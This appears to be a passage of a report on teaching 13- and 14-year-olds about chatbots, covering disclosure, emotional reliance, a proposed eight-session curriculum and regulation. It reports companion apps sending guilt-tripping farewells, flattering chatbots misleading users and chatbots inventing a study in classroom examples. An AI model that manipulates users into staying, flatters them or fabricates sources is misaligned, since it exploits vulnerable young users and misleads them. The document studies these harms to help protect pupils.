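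The trial was due to end in July 2026, but the researchers had published no results by early December. Results from the task on describing a situation will need careful interpretation, because a lesson that encourages pupils to give a chatbot more context may also encourage them to reveal more about their families. For example, a pupil who wants help with a speech for her brother's wedding will get a better draft if she tells the chatbot about him. None of the outcomes in the registry entry measures how much personal information pupils disclose.

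## Privacy and online safety lessons, and what young people tell chatbots

Even a pupil who catches every mistake a chatbot makes can tell it things she later regrets. None of the trials of AI lessons in Estonia, France and China measured what pupils told a chatbot about themselves. The nearest evidence on whether teaching can change what pupils disclose comes from lessons in older subjects, namely privacy, internet safety and the prevention of sexual abuse. A school also has to decide what change it wants, because a pupil who stops confiding in a chatbot may not confide in anybody else.

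### How much young people confide

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. Of the 758 who had used an AI companion, 24% (about 17% of all the teenagers surveyed) had given one personal or private information, and 4% did so frequently.

The true share of companion users who have shared personal information is probably higher. The question gave real names, locations and secrets as examples, so a teenager who had described quarrels with her father might still have answered no. A third of the same users had talked to a companion instead of a person about something important or serious, which is hard to do without revealing anything personal. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) also reports that Robb suspected some teenagers had counted ordinary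 use of ChatGPT, so some of the 758 may not have been companion users in the usual sense. Teenagers who had only asked ChatGPT about homework would lower the share.

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who had asked a chatbot, 43% did so at least monthly and 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that so many may have found it helpful more because chatbots flatter users than because the advice was good.

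Most of these young people (63%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot in this way. AJMC (2026), an American health care publication, reports that 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These are probably shares of everyone who had asked a chatbot for advice, which would mean that about one in six had told a trusted adult. AJMC presents them as shares of those who had told somebody, but then more than half of that group would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult.

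The 63% figure is based on whether young people had told anyone about using the chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about the problem. A boy may have discussed his panic attacks with his mother without mentioning that he had also asked ChatGPT about them. McBain and colleagues found that people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot too (1.9 times the odds), so for many the chatbot was an addition to other help. The survey cannot show how many had no other help, and its figures on those who asked a chatbot come from only about 200 people.

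### What draws disclosure out

Robb and Mann asked users of AI companions to choose up to three reasons for using them. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). But 17% said they had someone to talk to at any time, 14% said companions do not judge them, and 12% said they could say things they would not tell friends or family.

Chad Sussex, an assistant principal in Iowa, told Klein that pupils may feel they can say anything to a chatbot because it will not pass it on to someone in their class. They are largely right, but they may overlook what the company can do with their messages. In June 2025, the terms of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable license" to use whatever users typed. Robb and Mann point out that this could cover a teenager's secrets even after she deletes her account. A lesson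 about data collection therefore addresses a danger that may matter less to pupils than embarrassment in front of people they know.

Posts on Reddit support this explanation. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed quotations from 3,930 posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some writers said they could speak freely because no real person was there to judge them. Others liked getting support immediately, without waiting for an appointment or asking permission. One found it easier to describe panic in a role play than to explain it to someone directly, and another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person.

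These are good reasons to confide in something, and a privacy warning does not remove them. A pupil who stops using the chatbot still needs somewhere to say what she cannot say at home.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Companies can also make a chatbot more or less inviting by changing how it writes. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested this with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each child. Everyone read two conversations of about 175 words, in random order, in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said it cared, praised the pupil for being brave and promised constant support. In the "transparent" version, it said that AI has no feelings and described what many students go through. In both versions, it encouraged the pupil to speak to the group.

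| | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Children who preferred it | 67% | 14% |
| Parents who preferred it for their child | 53% | 29% |
| Children's rating of emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Children's rating of how human it seemed | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Children's rating of trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Children's rating of helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

*Ratings run from 1 to 5. The other children and parents liked both styles equally. The percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 children who wanted neither.*

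Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, because the gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their model. But that gap (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant. With about 280 children, a gap of 0.41 would be hard to attribute to chance in a simple comparison of averages. Children may therefore find a chatbot that says it has no feelings somewhat less helpful, as well as feel less close to it.

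The paper also describes the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable children. Children who preferred it had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 compared with 51.9) and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9). On these scales, the reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the children who preferred the relational style were fairly typical, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were less anxious than average. The preference for the relational style therefore seems to be common, with a few untroubled children as the exception. A lesson aimed only at pupils whom teachers consider vulnerable would miss most of those who find this style attractive.

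Kim and colleagues' experiment cannot confirm that children who feel closer to a chatbot tell it more, because the children read conversations rather than having them and the researchers did not measure disclosure. It may well be true, and they cite earlier research that links this kind of language with willingness to confide. The pupil's lines also differed between the versions ("Today was awful" in one, "Today wasn't good" in the other), so the chatbot's style may not account for the whole difference in closeness.

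### Emotional reliance in teenagers' own words

Confiding in a chatbot can turn into emotional reliance. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts on a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, written by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", the posts can show what emotional reliance is like but not how common it is.

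Writers who explained why they had started mostly mentioned distress. They described the chatbot as a way of coping in 39 posts and mentioned loneliness in 24, compared with ten for creativity and eight for boredom. Some had built a character to replace an absent or hostile parent. Writers reported losing sleep, neglecting friends and getting worse marks, and one had spent 89 hours on a screen in a week. In 15 posts, writers described quitting and then going back, often when they felt low.

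Most young people who use AI do not report this kind of difficulty. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 20% of children who used AI said that going without it for a month would be somewhat or very hard, including 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, 42% said it would be somewhat or very hard. These figures cover all uses of AI, so some children may have had homework help in mind.

The Reddit posts give some idea of how teenagers cut down:

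| What the posts described | Number of posts (of 318) |
|---|---|
| Realising that their use was harming them | 40 |
| Asking other users how to quit | 36 |
| Using it less after making friends, finding a partner or becoming busy | 18 |
| Losing interest after the company tightened its filters | 17 |

Realising the harm was the most common theme, but it was often not enough to make people stop. In sixty posts, writers were frustrated at using the chatbot too much, and many of them wanted to stop but felt unable to. Several who had found friends or a partner said the urge faded. This suggests that having friends or a partner may help more than recognising the harm, although teenagers who were already recovering may have found it easier to make friends. People who quit without difficulty also have little reason to post about it, so the forum probably under-represents them.

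In the larger Reddit analysis, Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew the AI was artificial could still feel guilt and grief. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some characters encouraged such feelings by acting upset when users said they were taking a break. A lesson reminding these users that nobody is waiting for a reply would tell them nothing new, so they might gain more from practising how to end the conversation.

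### Privacy concern, knowledge and behaviour

Many privacy lessons are based on the idea that people who understand and worry about data collection will reveal less. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies covering 75,269 participants in 34 countries. People who worried more about privacy were just as likely to use social networks, but they shared less information and did more to protect it. People who knew more about privacy also took more protective measures.

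Researchers have argued for years about the privacy paradox, the idea that people's conduct contradicts their concern about privacy. Barth and de Jong (2017), in *The privacy paradox*, reviewed the literature and concluded that users worry about their privacy but do little to protect their data. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, object that researchers often infer a paradox merely from failing to find a significant link between concern and conduct. In the data that Baruh and colleagues combined, the correlation between concern and sharing plausibly lies between −0.18 and −0.07, which is small but reliably below zero.

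The two sides disagree less than they seem to. With a correlation of −0.13, about 54% of the people in the more worried half would be in the half that shares less, compared with 50% if concern made no difference. Concern therefore predicts sharing only weakly, and a teacher could not rely on raising it to reduce sharing. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a lesson that raised pupils' concern by an effect size of 0.5 would reduce sharing by less than 0.07. The correlation may not be causal at all, since Baruh and colleagues compared people who already differed in concern and did not review lessons.

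The finding on knowledge is more useful, because some protective measures keep working without further effort. If a chatbot lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, a pupil has to do so only once, whereas she has to remember to leave out a friend's name every time she types, even when she is upset. Privacy knowledge is therefore more likely to change pupils' settings than their messages. Most pupils already think that chatbots may train on what users type, so lessons need not spend long on this.

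A product's design can also work against privacy lessons. Changing how a website asks for information can alter how much people reveal, and designs meant to increase disclosure have tended to work better than those meant to reduce it. A chatbot that responds to each personal disclosure with a sympathetic question could encourage the user to reveal more with every reply.

### Safety lessons that rehearse what to do

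Internet safety lessons have long told children to keep their name, school and address from strangers. In 2020, David Finkelhor and colleagues reviewed youth internet safety education and compared its content with research on how children come to harm online. They found that online dangers such as bullying and sexual exploitation overlap heavily with the same dangers offline. They therefore recommended adding internet safety to established programmes on those subjects, which have better evidence behind them, instead of teaching it separately.

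By the same reasoning, a lesson about confiding in chatbots might fit better in a course on mental health or friendship than in one on how AI works. Pupils in mental health and friendship courses already discuss whom to turn to when something is wrong. But this is an argument from shared causes, and a school would need a trial to know whether the combined lesson works better.

Programmes against child sexual abuse offer stronger evidence on behaviour. A 2015 Cochrane review by Walsh and colleagues covered 24 trials of school programmes with 5,802 participants. Most of the trials measured knowledge, which improved. In two trials, with 102 children in total, researchers staged a risky situation, such as a stranger asking a child to come along, and watched what the child did. The odds of a protective response were almost six times as high among children who had been taught, though the true figure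 could plausibly be from 2 to 17.

Walsh and colleagues also looked at whether abused children told somebody. In three trials, the odds of telling were about 3.6 times as high among taught children, but the result became uncertain once the reviewers adjusted for pupils having taken part as whole classes. Three trials that checked for side effects found no increase in fear or anxiety. The trials did not establish that the lessons reduced abuse.

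In these programmes, the teacher can give a simple rule and have the class rehearse it, because a child should always refuse to leave with a stranger. Teachers have no such rule for chatbots, because confiding in one is sometimes reasonable and pupils have to judge what to say each time. The children in the staged trials were also much younger than most pupils who confide in companion chatbots. Schools could still borrow the combination of rehearsing a response and teaching children to tell someone, which pupils can practise just as well when the problem is self-harm or a frightening conversation with a chatbot.

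Children seem to need practice in telling adults when a chatbot shows them something inappropriate. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. But 17% of chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult about the latest incident. Because feelings and inappropriate content are different subjects, these figures don't establish that children fail to do what they say they would.

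### Should pupils disclose less?

One argument for telling chatbots less is privacy. Companies may keep intimate conversations for years, and a leak could expose a pupil's account of an eating disorder, or of the pregnancy of a friend who never agreed to the company's terms. Health is another concern. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest a link in both directions, in which young people with worse mental health seek out AI and using it may then make their problems worse. If so, confiding in a chatbot could lead young people to confide in it more without solving their problems.

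However, a pupil in distress may have no one else to turn to that evening. A survey researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) said that there are too few clinicians for the young people who need them, and that chatbots may help fill the gap if their advice is sound. Chatbots can also direct young people to human help. Of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support, rising to 48% among those who were lonely at least some of the time. These shares should be higher, but a pupil who types nothing about her feelings is unlikely to receive such information.

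Some of the teenagers on Reddit had lost access to companion chatbots because of age restrictions. One wrote that an app now off limits to minors had helped with managing mental health. These accounts don't prove that the app helped, but a pupil who heeds a warning about chatbots and has found no substitute might feel a similar loss.

A lesson could look successful even if it only stopped pupils from confiding in anyone. Suppose 100 pupils confide in a chatbot when they are distressed, and a lesson persuades 30 of them to stop. If 25 of the 30 now talk to a parent, counsellor or friend instead, the lesson has done a lot of good. If only five do, it has left 25 talking to nobody. A study that counted only what pupils typed would report the same 30% reduction in both cases.

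A better target is for pupils to give chatbots fewer unnecessary identifying details while remaining just as willing to ask for help. A girl who asks how to help a friend who has stopped eating lunch has to describe the problem, but she doesn't need to give the friend's name, school or Instagram account. A boy who needs a crisis line has to say which country he is in, but not his address. Pupils can learn to leave out these details and still ask for help, just as they can learn to check an answer without rejecting it.

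Leaving personal details out of a chat gives a pupil only limited protection. If she has logged in, the company may already have her email address, and an unusual enough story can identify her without a name. Leaving out details mostly protects the other people she writes about, such as a friend who has stopped eating. To protect her own privacy, she also needs to know how to change her settings and delete conversations.

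The second part is that more pupils tell a trusted person about a serious problem, whether or not they have also told a chatbot. The aim should be for them to talk about the problem itself. If a pupil tells her mother that she uses ChatGPT when she is sad, but not why she is sad, she has left out the more important information. A chatbot may even help if a pupil uses it to work out how to begin the conversation.

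Several of the Reddit writers turned to chatbots because their parents were absent or harmful, so telling them to talk to their parents would be useless or worse. A lesson needs to offer pupils several choices, including a school counsellor, another relative and a helpline, and have them decide in advance whom they would contact. The school also has to make sure that those adults have time to listen, because a pupil who has to wait six weeks for an appointment can get a reply from a chatbot in seconds.

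## What a curriculum worth testing would contain

The trials described so far each dealt with one kind of behaviour, such as checking a website or telling an adult about a problem. The curriculum proposed here combines these behaviours in eight 45-minute sessions for pupils aged 13 and 14. That comes to six hours, about as long as the media literacy courses in Nebraska and Bihar. Only the first two sessions draw on experiments with chatbots. The table marks the other six as inferences from other fields.

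| Session | What pupils should do afterwards | Why it might work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Try first, then ask | Write an answer or plan before opening a chatbot | They can compare the reply with their own work, and they still get practice | Indirect: experiments on chatbot help and learning, not on this lesson |
| 2. Judge right and wrong answers | Accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Immediate feedback corrects both kinds of mistake | Moderate: feedback made students follow a bad chatbot less, but hardly helped them spot its false claims |
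| 3. Check elsewhere | Look up the statement that matters most | A fixed routine is easy to remember | Inference from media literacy: Nebraska pupils doubled their scores on judging websites |
| 4. Flattery and pressure to stay | Discount praise, and leave when they want to | They recognise the tactic and have practised a response | Inference from inoculation: videos helped adults spot manipulative posts |
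| 5. How companies profit | Log off earlier and change their settings | Resisting a company feels like independence | Inference from food lessons: boys at one Texas school bought less junk food, but a shorter version in Spain did not cut it |
| 6. What the task needs | Leave out names and other needless details | They practise choosing what to type | Inference from privacy surveys, the weakest support of the eight |
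| 7. From chatbot to person | Tell somebody they trust about a serious problem | They have already rehearsed the first sentence | Inference from abuse prevention: rehearsal changed what young children did in staged tests |
| 8. Personal rules | Keep to a rule they chose | The rule names the moment when it applies | Inference only: students in Newark write such rules, but no trial has tested them |

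### Trying first and checking elsewhere

In Session 1, pupils spend five minutes alone on a problem before they ask a chatbot, then mark where its reply differs from what they wrote. The case for working alone first begins with what happens when students ask straight away. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which randomly chosen students got AI help earlier than others. They earned higher homework scores while they had the help, but had no detectable advantage in an exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that solving fraction problems with ChatGPT made people less persistent and hurt their performance when they then had to work without it.

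Neither experiment asked people to try the task themselves first. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists making a decision before seeing the AI's decision among the remedies for over-reliance that researchers have studied. It also notes that explanations from the AI do not reduce over-reliance on their own and can increase it.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest when a pupil's own answer would help. The researchers estimated that a chatbot arguing for a false answer would win over 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, and 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. When people were wrong and the chatbot argued for the right answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. Confidence therefore seems to protect people who are right from bad advice, without making people who are wrong much less likely to accept good advice. But people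 who were right and sure probably knew more about the question, and five minutes of trying cannot give pupils that knowledge, so Session 1 should work best on topics that the class has already studied.

In session 3, pupils get a card with three steps. First, they underline the statement that would do the most damage if it were false. Then they open a new tab and look for a page by a named person or organisation, scrolling past any AI summary. Finally, if the chatbot cited a source, they open it and find the sentence that supports the claim. The card also includes a warning that rewording the question, as many of the pupils Qiu and colleagues interviewed did, does not verify the answer.

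### Companions, companies and personal details

Session 4 needs realistic examples, and users of companion chatbots have described some. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another user's parents did not want her to go to a concert, and her companion told her they might not understand how much it meant to her. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. These messages made people engage for longer. Pupils would read several of these replies alongside ordinary friendly ones, identify the manipulative ones, and practise leaving without explaining themselves.

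The same session should cover flattery because it may affect schoolwork too. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that flattering, agreeable chatbots misled novices who were solving problems. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that complimented people in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them. The experiments did not randomize the compliments, so the chatbot may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade. The teacher can explain flattery without accusing anyone of bad intent. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) attribute it to training, in which people rate replies and tend to reward those that agree with them.

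Session 5 covers companies' motives, once pupils have seen the tactics. Pupils look up how several chatbot companies earn money and what the terms of use allow, then rewrite an advertisement to make it honest. The teacher must not exaggerate, for example by saying that companions are addictive. In a 21-day trial that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises, 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games, and the word games were more habit-forming.

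In Session 6, pupils edit messages before sending them. One message might ask for help apologising to a friend, Maya, for telling other people about her parents' divorce. The message has to include the fact that the writer broke a confidence and how the friend reacted, but not Maya's name, her school or the word "divorce". Other messages leave out something the task requires, and pupils have to add it, so that they do not simply learn to type less. They finish by changing their privacy settings together. Teaching this is recommended more often than it is tested. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of posts on a forum for teenagers, concludes that adolescents need to learn which information and decisions to keep under their own control.

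In Session 7, each pupil privately chooses two people to approach about a serious problem and writes the first sentence. Pairs then rehearse with an invented problem, including what to do if the first adult is busy. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching adolescents when to put human conversations first, though they did not test such a lesson. Pupils may use a chatbot to draft the sentence, because Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion chatbots helped people rehearse difficult social situations.

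Each personal rule in Session 8 specifies a moment and an action, such as "If I want to talk about a row after ten at night, I message my cousin first." "I will use AI responsibly" does not count, because nobody could tell when to apply it. A pupil may decide to keep using chatbots as much as before. Hossain argues that courses should aim to change how students use AI rather than how much they use it.

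Ten-minute boosters follow after two weeks and then once a term. Pupils judge a few new answers, go through the card from Session 3 and revise their rules. The boosters review skills rather than repeat warnings because, in the inoculation experiments with adults, only a review of how to spot the tactic clearly strengthened the effect. A booster did not help in the one sex education trial that tested it, so whether boosters would help here is also uncertain.

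### Session 2, minute by minute

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The teacher judges one chatbot answer aloud and explains the rules. Most of the next ten answers are right, but pupils do not know how many. |
| 5–27 | Pairs spend about two minutes on each answer. They write their own guess, read the chatbot's answer and choose "use it", "don't use it" or "check it". They get feedback at once. |
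| 27–34 | Each pair counts the right answers it rejected and the wrong ones it used. The class lists the clues people went by and decides which ones helped. |
| 34–41 | Pupils judge four new answers alone, three right and one wrong, without feedback. |
| 41–45 | They see their results. Each writes down one kind of answer to check in future and one kind to accept. |

Each pair of students gets three checks. To use one, they turn over a card with a worked sum or an extract from a reliable source, then decide whether to accept the answer. This lets them doubt an answer without rejecting it.

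Seven of the ten answers are right. Here are six of the ten:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When was the jar half full? | Day 5, because half the time gives half the growth. | Wrong. It was day 9. Test the answer by going forward a day: a jar half full on day 5 would be full on day 6. |
| Are two people in a group of 23 more likely than not to share a birthday? | Yes, the chance is about 51%. There are 253 pairs of people, and any pair could match. | Right, although most people expect a much lower figure. You can check the pairs: 23 × 22 ÷ 2 = 253. |
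| If the Earth were a ball 57 mm across, how high would Everest be? | Everest is about 9 km high and the Earth about 12,700 km across, so about 0.15 mm. | Wrong. The method is fine but the sum is not: 9 ÷ 12,700 × 57 is about 0.04. |
| Does 0.999… equal 1 if the nines never end? | Sharp question! Yes. A third is 0.333…, and three thirds make 1. | Right. The compliment is no evidence either way, but the thirds are. |
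| A bath is full to the brim, with ice floating in it. Will it overflow when the ice melts? | No. The ice already pushes aside its own weight in water. | Right. Try it at home with a full glass. |
| Does sleep affect exam marks? I need a study to cite. | Yes. A study of 2,140 pupils found that an extra hour's sleep raised marks by 12%. | Don't use it. The study does not exist. You could not tell by reading, so this is where to spend a check. |

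Most of these questions come from the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Their chatbot kept making the Everest mistake while arguing for a true claim, which shows pupils that a sound explanation can contain a wrong number. The question about 0.999… gives pupils practice in accepting true claims that sound odd. They need this practice because the chatbot had more trouble convincing people of the true answer than of the false one.

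A pupil who accepts everything gets seven of the ten right, while one who rejects everything gets three. The teacher should show the class both scores so that pupils see that suspicion alone works poorly. Accepting everything scores higher, but it leads pupils to cite invented studies in their essays.

Three wrong answers in ten are still more than pupils would meet on most homework, and this could make them too wary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference. The number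 of errors in a lesson therefore affects trust by itself, so the teacher has to tell pupils that somebody picked these answers for practice.

Some of the feedback suggests a follow-up question for pupils to ask the chatbot. When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to defend the wrong answer, "day 5", to the sourdough jar question, it gave in 54% of the time. Across all their questions, chatbots defending correct answers gave in only once in 1,467 conversations. But these chatbots had been told to defend their answers. An ordinary chatbot that tends to agree with users may drop a right answer when a pupil objects, so pupils should ask a neutral question ("How full would it be on day 6?") and avoid saying "I think you're wrong".

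### Age, classmates and pupils already attached to a companion

At 13, most American children have tried a chatbot, but many don't yet have settled habits. A course for nine-year-olds could come too early, like some of the failed abstinence programmes, which ended years before pupils faced the decisions they were about. Younger pupils may also understand trustworthiness differently. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, pupils aged 10 to 13 built more confident-sounding chatbots than pupils aged 14 to 18 did. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they did what their makers intended. The two age groups had only 39 pupils between them, so the difference is tentative. Still, teachers would do better to ask "Would you use this answer in your essay?" than "Is this chatbot trustworthy?"

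Pupils may think that everybody else lets a chatbot do their homework. An anonymous poll of the year group, taken before the course, would give them real figures to discuss. The idea comes from sex education, where successful courses tended to address what pupils believed their friends were doing. The poll could backfire if it shows that heavy use is normal. The class should then discuss why, and not treat the figure as a standard. Some pupils will refuse to use AI on principle, and they can do Session 2 on paper. Hossain warns against grouping them with pupils who use it sparingly.

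The poll should not cover companions, since asking about them could make some pupils curious and leave others feeling exposed. Session 4 uses invented characters for the same reason, and nobody has to describe their own chats. The school tells every pupil beforehand what the session is about and lets anyone do it privately with a counsellor instead.

A pupil who spends every evening with an AI companion may not be in trouble. *AI Is Turning Too Human* cautions against calling frequent use addiction, and calls for measures that distinguish frequent use from attachment and from use that damages everyday life. A counsellor could begin by asking what the companion provides and what the pupil has given up for it. If the pupil wants to cut down, they can plan together what the pupil will do on the first free evening, and with whom.

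Parents need a letter about this before Session 4. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts by parents and teenagers about AI companions. It found that teenagers were at least as aware of the risks as parents, and raised some that parents had missed. It advises parents to ask their children how they use companions rather than rely on monitoring.

### Preparing teachers

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of what educators do after AI literacy training. The researchers followed 87 educators on an online course for university staff, designed to take nine weeks at about four hours a week. As an assignment, the educators built 214 chatbots for teaching and other work. The researchers analysed 17,407 messages that the educators and later users exchanged with these chatbots over a year and a half.

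The educators had tested 91% of the ordinary ways each chatbot was later used, but only six of the 23 kinds of misuse (26%), such as asking for the answer outright or having the chatbot write an essay. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave an answer it should have withheld, its instructions already forbade doing so. The educators knew about the problem, but most had never tried to get the chatbot to break the rule.

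Educators also rarely applied other parts of the training. The course covered privacy, but only 1.6% of the instructions they wrote for chatbots mentioned confidentiality, and 9.6% mentioned that chatbots invent things. Educators mostly used what was in the course's ready-made template. About nine in ten chatbots had a role and background information, which had slots in the template. Only 31% included worked examples, which the course taught but the template left out.

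Xiao and colleagues had no earlier measurement and no untrained group, so these figures show what educators did after the course but not whether the course changed it. The educators and users were all adults, and building a chatbot is different from teaching a class of 13-year-olds. The results do suggest giving teachers finished materials instead of general principles. For Session 2, that means all the answers, the check cards and the wording of the feedback. Leaving blanks for local examples is risky, since 13% of the educators' instructions still had unfilled blanks.

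Teachers would prepare for a day. They would go through Session 2 as pupils, then teach ten minutes of it to colleagues playing difficult pupils. One rejects every answer, one jokes about a classmate's AI girlfriend, and one hints at self-harm. Xiao and colleagues recommend basing such tests on what earlier users did, so trainers should replace these roles with incidents from the first classes. Chatbot companies already offer schools training sessions, according to Gecker and Bynum, but they should not run the session on how they profit.

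### Crowded timetables and changing chatbots

Six hours is less than 1% of a school year, but schools hear the same argument for first aid, personal finance and road safety. A stronger objection than lack of time is that, if people who know a subject are hardest to mislead about it, six more hours of science might protect pupils from bad science answers as well as a course on chatbots would. The best response is to teach Sessions 1 to 3 inside science and history, using material the class has to cover anyway, and to put Sessions 4 and 7 in health education. The course would then take less extra class time but be harder to deliver in full, because several departments would have to cooperate. In Charleston, a district with 50,000 pupils, the deputy superintendent told Gecker and Bynum that preparing for AI lessons had been "a huge endeavor".

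Chatbots also change faster than textbooks. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their earlier experiments and GPT-5 in the last. On the same questions, flattery appeared in 40% of conversations with the older model and 8% with the newer one. But when GPT-5 argued for something false, it made misleading statements more often (84% compared with 66%), though the people who labelled the conversations often disagreed about what was misleading. A lesson that taught pupils to watch for compliments would have been less useful with the newer model.

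The card in Session 3 and the rehearsal in Session 7 do not depend on the chatbot model, but someone has to replace the answers in Session 2 and the farewells in Session 4 every year because they do. Individual teachers will not have time, so a ministry or university would have to do it. If nobody will pay for that, a school should leave out Session 4 rather than teach pupils to expect last year's tricks.

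### Teaching users or changing products

A company can remove a manipulative farewell for all users at once, while a school has to teach each pupil to resist it, even when the pupil is tired and lonely. Product design can matter for learning too. According to *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, students in a 2025 experiment who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored lower without it, and tutoring guardrails reduced the harm. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) also cites a large field experiment with high school mathematics students as a clear example of how much design matters.

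Lawmakers have started to act on this view. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York will prohibit a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from 1 January, and that California will require developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September, would bar both general chatbots and companions from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more, and its *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary promises.

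Others doubt that the laws will work as intended. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans would fail as they have on social media, and prefers transparency and parental controls. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear. *What Parents Can See* points out that content filters and age gates cannot catch emotional reliance. The same difficulty applies to products for teenagers. In *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids*, McCloskey (2026) complains that the safety features of OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens focus mainly on harmful content, while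 she worries more about how AI affects teenagers' thinking and social development.

The case for changing products first is strong for emotional reliance, because the pupils most at risk are the least able to act on a lesson and would lose nothing they value if the manipulation were removed. The case is much weaker for schoolwork and disclosure. A guardrail can stop a chatbot from giving a pupil the answer, but the guardrails that Xiao and colleagues studied often failed, and the pupil can open a different chatbot in another tab. Companies can't make every answer true, and a girl deciding whether to mention her friend's name has to make a judgment that no law can settle for her. Banning pupils from using chatbots is not a substitute for teaching them either. Nurenberg (2026), in *'Just Say No' Didn't Keep Teens Off Drugs*, argues that teachers who hate AI have all the more reason to teach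 AI literacy.

Lessons that make pupils responsible for resisting a guilt-tripping companion chatbot give its maker an excuse not to change it. Session 5 should therefore include what the law requires of companies and how to report one that breaks it. If New York's ban removes the manipulative farewells, teachers there can drop the half of Session 4 about them and spend the time on checking.

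## How to measure reliance and disclosure

The curriculum is meant to change what pupils do, such as accepting a wrong answer or typing a friend's name into a chatbot, and most existing tests would miss such changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which had people perform a task. Researchers can borrow better measures of reliance from experiments on how adults take advice, but there is much less to borrow for disclosure.

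### Acceptance and changes of mind

The simplest measure of reliance is to show pupils a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers and count how many of each they accept:

*H* = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown

*F* = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Over-reliance is *F* and under-reliance is 1 − *H*. Researchers need both, but they often measure only one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight under-reliance.

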